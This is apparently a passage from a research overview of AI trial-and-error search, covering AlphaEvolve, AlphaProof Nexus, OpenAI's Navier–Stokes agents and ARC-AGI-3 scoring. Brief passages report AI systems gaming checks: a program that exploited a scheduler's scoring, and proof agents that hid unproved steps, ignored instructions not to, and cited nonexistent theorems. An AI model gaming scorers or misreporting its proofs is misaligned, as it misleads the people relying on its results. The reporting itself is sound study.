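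Whether RLVR narrows or extends what a model can solve therefore depends on how many attempts the user can make. In these experiments, RLVR helps greatly when the user makes only one attempt. It also helps a user who chooses by voting, if training makes a rare correct answer the most common one. Losing rare correct answers matters mainly to a user who has a reliable test and can run hundreds or thousands of attempts. For that user, the measured losses range from less than a point to about five points, and both studies found training methods that reduced or reversed them. Both studies used small models and mathematics problems, so the gains and losses may differ for the much larger models that developers now train on many kinds of task.

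## What has large-scale trial and error by AI discovered?

Language models can make thousands of attempts at an unsolved problem, and for some problems a program can check every attempt. Since 2023, these searches have produced new mathematics, including a solution to one of the best-known open problems. It is harder to establish how much the search itself contributed, because people still choose the problems, supply many of the starting ideas and decide which results to publish.

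### Searching through programs

Many of these searches look for a program that produces the answer rather than the answer itself. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why with a puzzle about networks. The aim is to join 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a loop of three or four links. Hill climbing that adds or removes one link at a time could easily stop at an irregular local optimum. The best network is very regular, so a short program can build it. Most of the irregular ones have no short description, so a search through short programs is less likely to find them.

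The search then works like this:

1. A person supplies a simple starting program and a second program that scores results.
2. The system picks a high-scoring program from its pool and shows it to a language model, along with some earlier attempts and their scores.
3. The language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The system runs the changed program and scores what it produces.
5. The new program joins the pool with its score, and the system returns to step 2.

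This is an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model makes the altered copies. The pool also includes some programs that work differently from the rest, to reduce the risk of the search getting stuck.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch used trial and error in 2023 to find new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a many-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. It changed a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, released in May 2025, can change whole files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples because it uses stronger models.

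AlphaEvolve often runs one search inside another. Asking a language model for a new program takes far more computation than adding a link to a network, so the language model searches for programs that are good at finding networks. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best network found so far, and may try millions of networks in that time.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

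AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 matrix whose entries are 2-by-2 matrices, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

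*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. Strassen's method takes 49, and mathematicians can apply it repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. They already knew some methods that take fewer than 49, but could not apply those repeatedly. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard numerical program for finding multiplication methods, and it reached the successful version through 15 changes. Programs scored higher for finding methods with fewer multiplications and for finding them more often from random starting points. A change could therefore raise the score by making 49 easier to reach, even if it did not lead to 48.

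The method saves one multiplication in 49, or about 2%. Applying it repeatedly compounds the saving. For matrices with about a million rows, ten rounds would save 19% of the multiplications.

A second team soon removed the need for complex numbers, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). Besides its 48 multiplications, that version needed 315 additions and other simple operations. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) cut the 315 to 204 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*. The best comparable version of Strassen's method still needs fewer operations in total, with 49 multiplications and 156 others. The new method is useful mainly for very large matrices, where each "multiplication" multiplies two large blocks and takes much more computation than an addition.

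### AlphaEvolve's other results

AlphaEvolve improved the best known methods for multiplying matrices of 14 sizes, though it only matched the existing records for 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 matrices. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and a faster way of dividing up matrix calculations that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

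Other researchers have since beaten several of the mathematical records:

| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.21 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
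| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3482 |

The last row is the most relevant to how people set up a search. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) restated the problem to make it easier to optimise and to allow a wider class of functions. All three search methods they tried then reached 0.3482 for $20 each. Restating the problem improved the result far more than AlphaEvolve's search had under the old formulation.

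### Does evolution beat simple sampling?

The complicated part of these systems is the pool of programs and the rules for choosing from it. A simpler system could ask the language model for a new program each time and keep the best. Novikov and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the model the same starting program every time. This version did clearly worse than the full system on matrix multiplication and on a sphere-packing problem.

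Comparisons by outside researchers have been less favourable to evolution. Gideoni and colleagues spent $20 per method on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they used a similar system called ShinkaEvolve. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A second simple method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, did so on six. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have affected individual results.

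They also found that the instructions can matter as much as the search, so a system can look better than its rivals because it was given a better prompt. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs when it had expert hints about packing circles, but in one of three without them.

A fair comparison of evolution and independent sampling also has to give both the same budget, which researchers have usually measured by the number of programs generated. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) showed in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that this measure favours evolution. An evolutionary system's prompt contains the current program and some earlier ones, so each new program uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for one sampled independently. For the same money, independent sampling can make about six times as many attempts.

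The researchers ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, 40 times each, and compared them with 8,000 independent samples per task. The table gives the range of evolution's advantage across the three systems.

| Task | Same number of programs | Same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Sending data between data centres | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
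| Scheduling database transactions | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 0% | 0% |

The Heilbronn problem is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that evolution did well on it because editing a good arrangement kept improving it, whereas on the other tasks starting over worked almost as well. The transaction figures exclude programs that exploited the scoring, including one that scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions.

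These results may understate what evolution can do in a long search. The comparison covered only about the first fifth of the evolutionary record because the independent samples ran out. By then independent sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks, but evolution had not. The result can also depend on how researchers divide the budget. In an earlier paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the same team found a task on which the system that looked worst after one run was the best after 40.

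In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) used a language model for hill climbing. They kept only the best program so far and asked the model for hundreds of edits to it in each round. Using eight graphics processors and models with 20 to 24 billion parameters, the method beat AlphaEvolve's result on circle packing in under five hours and on minimum overlap in 12 hours. It fell short of AlphaEvolve on sums and differences of sets, where it did no better than repeated sampling.

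I think the evidence supports building on earlier attempts for problems where small improvements accumulate. There is much less evidence for using elaborate methods to manage a pool of attempts.

### Searching for proofs

An evolutionary search needs a way to rank partial solutions, but a proof is either complete or not. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus ranks unfinished proofs. Language models write proofs that the Lean program checks, and a cheaper model compares unfinished proofs in pairs and picks the one that looks more promising. These comparisons give each unfinished proof a rating, like a chess player's, which guides the search.

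The system solved nine of 353 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers.

A basic version had no pool and no ratings. Its agents worked separately, each writing a proof, reading Lean's error messages and revising. It solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the harder ones. The team tested it only on problems that the full system had already solved, so the test could not show whether the basic version would solve any that the full system missed.

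Lean's checks were important because the unfinished proofs were often misleading. Some hid the whole difficulty in one unproved step that restated the theorem in different words, and the agents kept doing this when told not to. Others relied on "known" theorems that did not exist. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question the mathematician meant to ask. In two cases the system proved a statement that used the wrong meaning of "density", and the team had to correct the statement and run the search again.

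### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

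OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1 the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others looked for a breakdown. Nearly 100 agents then solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.

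They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had this help and consisted of about 10,000 agents that could message one another. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

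The agents used trial and error at several levels, trying different problems, both possible answers and many approaches. Their work did not amount to 10,000 independent attempts, because they shared results and people redirected them along the way. Intermediate results such as the Euler solution remained available to every later attempt, like Hora's stable units. OpenAI's account does not include the number of failed approaches or an estimate of whether a smaller group would have succeeded.

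The agents also started from human ideas. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster was using the same approach with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method, which OpenAI denied.

The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million.

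### Elliptic curves of high rank

The search for elliptic curves depended much more on the number of trials. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another solution in fractions. Repeating constructions like this gives infinitely many more. On this curve they all come from one starting point, so its rank is 1. If the solutions come from two independent starting points, the rank is 2, and so on.

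Elliptic curves of high rank are extremely rare. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* credits the next two records, 30 on August 20, 2026 and 31 three days later, to Anthropic's Claude, working with Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell. By November, two teams had found three curves of rank at least 32.

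Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes an estimate that the searchers had gone through about 10¹⁹ curves by then. They guided the search with a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which takes slices of a special surface and produced all the record curves. For years his surface was the only useful one, but from August 2026 the amateur number theorist Samuel Li found several more. Better surfaces produce more promising candidates, which matters when only three in 10¹⁹ succeed.

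Checking a discovery is easy. *Rank ≥ 32*, a page kept by the mathematician Andrej Dujella, gives the equation of one of the curves and 32 points on it. A computer can confirm that each point satisfies the equation and that the points are independent. This proves that the rank is at least 32, but the curve might have more independent points that nobody has found.

Epoch AI had listed the rank-30 problem hoping that an AI would need a useful new idea to solve it, but the record was broken without one. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and searching more curves cannot prove that they do.

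### Where these searches work

In all of these searches, testing an answer was much easier than finding one. A computer can multiply out a matrix method or check a point on a curve almost instantly. Even the 17 hours spent on the Navier–Stokes proof were short for a problem that had been open for decades. The tests were also reliable, apart from flaws in some of the scoring programs.

Most of the searches could measure partial progress too. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did best when small changes produced small differences in the score, and that it sometimes did poorly otherwise. AlphaProof Nexus had to add its own ratings, and OpenAI's researchers judged which intermediate results were worth passing on. The elliptic curve search relied less on measuring partial progress because it could try so many curves. A biologist who needs six months to test a candidate has neither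 advantage, and AlphaEvolve's designers excluded problems that require experiments by hand.

### What published successes leave out

Suppose 40 teams use the same method on different open problems, and each has a 5% chance of success. On average two will succeed, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If only the successful teams publish, the method will appear to work every time.

AlphaProof Nexus is a useful exception because its developers reported the failures. It succeeded on 2.5% of the Erdős problems and 9% of the sequence conjectures. The developers put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem, but the cost per solution is much higher once failures are included. If each of the 353 Erdős problems cost $300 to attempt, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each problem solved.

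Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported its failures as well as its successes. It matched the best known result on most of them, beat it on several, and fell short of it on some. The researchers acknowledge that experts using older methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

A success also does not show which part of the method was responsible. Gideoni and colleagues point out that a system may make a real discovery without being a good search method, since the discovery may be mostly due to the language model, the prompt or the way the problem was stated. To find out, researchers have to run a simpler method on the same problem with the same budget. They can do that for $20 on a circle-packing problem, but repeating the Navier–Stokes search without letting the agents message each other could cost millions.

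## Can intelligence be measured by counting attempts?

A mechanic who finds an engine fault on the second try probably understands engines better than one who replaces 40 parts first. Knowledge lets a solver skip candidates that would fail, so the number of failures before a success is a rough guide to how much the solver knew. Two tests of AI use this idea. The Survival Game (2025) counts wrong answers, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) counts moves in unfamiliar video games.

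### The Survival Game

In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) modelled their test on natural selection. They imagine the members of a species queuing outside a room, where each has to answer a question. Anyone who answers wrongly vanishes, and the species survives if any member answers correctly. A species counts as more intelligent if it loses fewer members before one answers correctly.

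The test uses many questions and looks at the mean number of failures and the variance, which measures how widely the numbers are spread. These put the solver at one of three levels:

- Limited: the mean and the variance are both infinite.
- Capable: the mean is finite but the variance is infinite.
- Autonomous: the mean and the variance are both finite.

Strictly speaking, neither can be infinite if the search space is finite. Someone trying every combination of a four-dial lock fails at most 9,999 times. Zhan and colleagues treat the number of failures as infinite when it is close to that of an exhaustive search, because in most problems nobody could practically make that many attempts.

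In practice, they look at how quickly high numbers of failures become rare. Suppose the probability of x failures is proportional to 1/xᵅ, where α is the decay rate. The mean is the sum of each number of failures times its probability, so its terms are proportional to x/xᵅ. This sum stays finite, however many candidates there are, only if α is greater than 2. The variance depends on a sum of terms proportional to x²/xᵅ, so it stays finite only if α is greater than 3.

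The table shows the effect of making the search space 100 times larger, for problems where the solver fails at least once. The spread is the square root of the variance.

| Decay rate | Level | Mean failures, 10,000 candidates | Mean failures, 1,000,000 candidates | Spread, 10,000 candidates | Spread, 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Limited | 77 | 766 | 501 | 16,000 |
| 2.5 | Capable | 1.9 | 1.9 | 12 | 39 |
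| 3.5 | Autonomous | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A model's level can differ between two sets of problems even when its accuracy on one attempt is the same. In both of the imaginary sets from the discussion of coverage, half of the first attempts succeed. On the equally hard problems, the model fails once on average, with a variance of 2, and is at the Autonomous Level. On the problems of varying difficulty, the probability of x failures is 1/((x + 1)(x + 2)). This probability falls at a rate of 2, so the model fails very many times on a few problems, which makes the mean infinite and puts the model at the Limited Level.

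### Counting failures from a ranking

Zhan and colleagues counted a model's failures from how it ranked the possible answers, not from repeated attempts. An image-recognition model scores every possible label, and the researchers treated the labels, from highest score to lowest, as its sequence of guesses. If a picture shows a fox and the model ranks "wolf" and "husky" above "fox", that counts as two failures. For language models, they had the model predict each next word of a text written by a person, and counted how many words it ranked above the one the person had used.

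| Task | Level reached |
|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | From Limited to nearly Autonomous, depending on the program |
| Classifying and finding images | Limited |
| Searching for documents | Limited |
| Recommending products, films and music | Limited, with decay rates below 1 |
| Beginners' programming tasks | Mostly Limited, approaching Capable |
| Competition mathematics | Limited, approaching Capable |
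| Elementary arithmetic problems | Limited, far from Capable |
| Answering questions and writing | Limited |

The digit results fit the idea that knowledge reduces failures, because the best program was the one designed for images. But there are only ten digits, so no program can fail more than nine times, and even with random guessing the number of failures has a finite mean and variance. The level therefore depends on extrapolating from a very short list of numbers as if it continued indefinitely.

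The language results have more serious problems. A person who wrote "the journey was long" could just as well have written "tiring", but the test counts "tiring" as a failure if the model ranks it first. Zhan and colleagues assume that the number of failures before reaching any good answer is proportional to the number before reaching the person's answer, but they acknowledge that they have not verified this.

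The ranking is also fixed before the first failure, so the model cannot learn from its mistakes. In the elementary arithmetic problems, it had to give the number straight after the question, without writing out any working, but in competition mathematics it predicted each word of a person's solution after seeing all the earlier words. This difference may explain why the models, oddly, did better on competition problems than on elementary arithmetic.

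### The projection of 10²⁶ parameters

Zhan and colleagues also estimated how large a language model would have to be to reach the Autonomous Level. They measured the decay rates of Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, plotted them against size on logarithmic scales, and extended a straight line until the decay rate reached 3. This happened at about 10¹⁸ parameters for mathematics, law and programming, and at 10²⁶ for predicting general internet text. Just loading a model of the larger size would take 5 × 10¹⁵ Nvidia H100 processors, and they calculated that computers improving at the pace of Moore's law would take 70 years to support it.

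The largest model Zhan and colleagues measured was 144 times the size of the smallest, but they extended the line by a further factor of about 10¹⁵, so a small error in its slope would change the estimate enormously. If the slope were twice as steep, the estimate for general text would fall from 10²⁶ to about 3 × 10¹⁸. The estimate could also be too low, because improvement on several tasks was already slowing in the largest models, which is why they described their straight line as optimistic.

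Loading a model with 10¹⁸ parameters would take about 50 million H100s. Models made great progress in 2026 without approaching that size. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes question, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. These proofs contradict the paper's conclusion that solving human tasks with current AI technology is "extremely difficult, if not impossible", but not its fitted line, since a solver can fail thousands of times before finding a proof.

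ARC-AGI-3 is a fairer comparison because its score depends on how many moves a solver makes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It used an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on one graphics processor for nine hours. The model is about two and a half times the size of the largest Qwen2.5 model in the projection, and nearly six million times smaller than 10¹⁸ parameters. The result shows that a model can learn to solve unfamiliar problems in relatively few attempts without being astronomically large, but it does not measure the same decay rate because the games differ from the projection's language tasks. The projection also varied only model size, while Frieder's system tested hypotheses about each game and recorded which ones failed.

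### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is based on a different definition of intelligence. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can obtain almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills.

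Chollet's original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consisted of puzzles in which the solver had to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Trial and error was quite effective. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of handwritten operations. The test could not penalise the wrong combinations, because the program tried them internally.

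In March 2026 the Foundation, which Chollet set up with Mike Knoop, replaced the puzzles with games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a key, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and published only 25 of the 135 games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only those that at least two people finished.

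### Working out a score

Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, an AI earns this score for each level that it completes:

(human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure comes from people playing the game for the first time. It is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed the level, so if four or five people did, it is the third-lowest count. Later levels are harder and count for more, with level 1 weighted 1, level 2 weighted 2, and so on.

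Suppose an AI completes the first four levels of a five-level game:

| Level | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.42 and the weights add up to 15, so the AI scores 29.5% for the game. An AI that beats the human figure can earn slightly more than 1 for a level, up to a cap, but no game score can exceed 100%.

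Squaring the ratio of human to AI actions heavily penalizes brute force. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as a person scores 1% for the level, instead of the 10% it would score without squaring. To limit the cost of testing, the Foundation also stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. An AI that completed every level on its last permitted action would score 4%.

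A preview contest in 2025 gave some idea of what search could achieve. The winning program learned to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58%. The runner-up built a map of the situations it had reached, and scored 6.71%. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes both as exploring as many actions as possible to try to find a winning combination by chance.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize (2026) announced the test with the claim that humans score 100%, a figure based on at least two people having finished every game. The human figure for each level also leaves out everyone who failed to complete it.

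### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. By December, one had scored 100%.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
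| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The setups differ in how much of the model's earlier reasoning and moves they keep. OpenAI found that the software connecting GPT-5.6 Sol to the games deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. Chollet told The Decoder, a technology news site, that such settings were acceptable if they were available to all users and had not been developed for the test.

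The Foundation now reports results both with and without preserved reasoning. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, which makes it easier to compare models from different companies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that preserving reasoning raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. In another run with preserved reasoning, at the highest effort setting, Astra scored 98.6%. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

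The ARC Prize Foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even an AI that solved a game might have to explore much more than a person. It now thinks this is true of brute-force methods but not of the best models. Once such a model has learned how a game works, it usually needs about as many actions as a person.

The December 4 results also covered a contest for systems that run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, while the $700,000 grand prize remained unclaimed. The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. ARC Prize does not regard Astra's success as proof of artificial general intelligence because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

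### Trials that the score leaves out

The rules count only actions that affect the game. A model can reason for any length of time, or run other software, without lowering its score.

If the owner of the bicycle lock had an exact computer model of its mechanism, they could try all 10,000 combinations in the model and then dial only the right one on the real lock. Counting only attempts on the real lock would make this look like a correct first guess, although the search was exhaustive. Similarly, an AI that has learned the rules of a game can try thousands of moves internally and play only the best.

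In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against past moves and use it to plan. The models scored about 99% on the public games. That score leaves out some trials in the real games, as well as any simulated in the program. If a game's score was below 80, the researchers ran it again with another model or a higher effort setting and kept the better result, so the actions in the rejected run weren't counted.

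GPT-6 Astra also built search programs when ARC Prize let it write and run code in a separate experiment. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' movements, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. In its main test, it planned in a compact notation of its own, and much of its reasoning was hidden even from ARC Prize, so outsiders cannot count how many plans it considered and rejected.

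It is less clear that extra reasoning explains Astra's high score. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7% even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", only 3.2 points below its best result. Astra could still have searched internally at that setting, because it does a great deal of computation to choose each word and can plan in its notes. But if long deliberation had been replacing most of the trials, the score would probably have fallen much further.

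Internal trials cannot replace all real ones, because a player has to learn what a key does, by pressing it or inferring from something similar, before simulating its effects. The number of actions is therefore a reasonable measure of how much experience a player needs to learn the rules, but a poor measure of how much the player searches after learning them.

### Which costs should count?

The Foundation counts actions partly because it can count them the same way for people and machines, whereas nobody knows how to compare the computation in a person's brain with a model's. Fewer actions also mean fewer chances to do damage, which matters more for a robot near a lift shaft than for a player who can restart a game.

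The weight given to actions should depend on what they cost. Suppose one solver needs ten actions and $50 of computation, while another needs 100 actions and $1 of computation. If each action costs a cent, the totals are $50.10 and $2, so the second solver is cheaper. If each action is a laboratory test that costs $100, the totals are $1,050 and $10,001, so the first is cheaper.

These costs can be combined by expressing them in money, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost per task alongside performance. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. By this measure people were much more efficient, even though Astra used fewer actions. The Foundation also estimated that the energy a tester's brain used per game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity, about 500,000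 times less than Astra's cost. But that compares the full price of using Astra with only the energy cost of a person. Prices can also fall without any change in how a model solves problems.

Computation does not depend on prices, but counting only the computation a solver uses during the test favours solvers that did more work beforehand, such as Jones's more heavily trained Hex programs. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe an evolutionary search that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using 30 seconds of processor time on each. It had no neural network to train, but its designers had given it ways of recognising basic patterns. Neither its computation nor its cost of $0.000035 per puzzle includes the knowledge they used to choose them.

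Training data comes closest to what Chollet meant by experience. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, limiting the data to see how much the model could learn from a few examples. Large models are harder to assess in this way because their training may include practice on similar tasks. In one ARC-AGI-2 test, Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual numbering of colours although its instructions did not mention it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC data.

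Private games reduce this advantage but cannot remove it, since a model may have practised on thousands of other games that work similarly. People also have relevant experience. The Foundation's testers had never seen its games, but they had spent years learning how objects move, block one another and fit together, and nobody knows how much training data that experience is equivalent to.

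## Is selective search the essence of general intelligence?

A test that counts attempts takes for granted that solving a problem means trying things. Some researchers go further and hold that general intelligence is selective search, or something close to it. Their arguments support four different claims, and evidence against one may leave the others standing:

1. Search is sufficient for intelligence. A machine that searches well enough could solve any problem that people can.
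2. Search is necessary for intelligence. No system could solve such a wide range of problems without it.
3. Intelligence consists in choosing well what to try.
4. All new knowledge begins in blind variation, which means trying something before anyone knows whether it will work.

Suppose a mechanic has to repair an unfamiliar engine. If search is sufficient, the mechanic can fix it by trying repairs and learning from the results. If search is necessary, the mechanic has no other way to fix it. If intelligence consists in choosing well, a good mechanic picks promising repairs to try. And if all new knowledge begins in blind variation, the first successful repair of a previously unseen fault must have started as a guess.

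### The heuristic search hypothesis

In 1962, Simon came close to claiming that search is sufficient for general intelligence. He wrote that all human problem solving, however clumsy or brilliant, consists only of "varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". In his view, people search enormous spaces of possibilities by processes no more sophisticated than those of biological evolution. His claim was about problem solving, which leaves out much that people call intelligence, such as following a conversation.

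Fourteen years later, Newell and Simon proposed the heuristic search hypothesis, which is that symbol systems (machines or brains that store and manipulate symbols) solve problems by generating symbol structures, such as the lines of a proof, and modifying them until they have a solution. Newell and Simon thought that any real system has to work this way because its computing resources are scarce compared with the difficulty of its problems. But they wrote that no single "intelligence principle" explains intelligence, just as no vital principle explains life.

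They compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease. Many diseases have other causes, but the theory is still valuable because it helps doctors know what kind of cause to look for. A hypothesis of this kind is hard to refute. One problem that people solve without search would be no stronger evidence against it than scurvy, a vitamin deficiency, is against germ theory.

Newell and Simon had a demanding test for explanations of how a particular person solved a particular problem. As Ohlsson (2012) describes in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, the researchers asked someone to think aloud while solving a puzzle and listed the actions that the person considered. They then traced the order in which the person tried them, inferred the rules behind each choice, and wrote the rules as a computer program. The explanation succeeded only if the program solved the puzzle by roughly the same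 steps as the person.

The method worked for many puzzles, but it had no systematic way to combine results from different people, and the search for strategies that people use on all problems failed. Ohlsson still considers heuristic search the central part of what psychologists know about unfamiliar problems, but calls the theory "seriously incomplete" because it does not explain where people get their search spaces and strategies. For example, someone who sees a locked bicycle as a problem about digits will search through combinations, while someone else will fetch a bolt cutter.

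Most search programs have needed people to define the search space and the test for success. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, and AlphaEvolve with a program that scored its results. The claim that search is sufficient for general intelligence would be doubtful if programs with ample computation still failed at everyday problems until somebody defined the space and the test. The models that worked out the rules and goals of the ARC-AGI-3 games did so without this help, but they had already learned a great deal from human writing, so their success does not show that search alone would be enough.

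### Insight without prior trials

The oldest objection comes from the Gestalt psychologists. In the early 20th century, behaviourists held that an animal in a wholly unfamiliar situation can only act at random, as Thorndike's cats did. The Gestalt psychologists replied that people and animals sometimes fail at a problem, stop, and then produce a solution without further trials. They attributed this to restructuring, in which the solver sees the parts of the situation in a new relation to one another.

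Newell and Simon answered that the trials take place in the head, as may have happened when Köhler's chimpanzees sat still. But a pause looks the same whether or not a search is going on, so their answer needs independent evidence.

In 1987 the psychologists Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people to rate every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution. The ratings rose steadily on algebra problems but hardly changed on insight puzzles until just before the answer came. The flat ratings on insight puzzles are evidence against a mental form of hill climbing, in which the solver would feel each improvement. They do not rule out a search with no useful feedback, since someone trying combinations on a bicycle lock also feels no closer to opening it after 5,000 wrong ones.

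Simon and Craig Kaplan tested insight more directly in 1990 with the mutilated checkerboard. People usually began by trying to cover the board with dominoes, and looked for a different way to think about the problem only after repeated failures. Those whose board had the words "bread" and "butter" on alternate squares found the solution sooner than those with a blank board, because the words made it easier to notice that every domino covers one square of each kind. In this puzzle at least, insight followed a search among descriptions of the problem, and clues could shorten that search.

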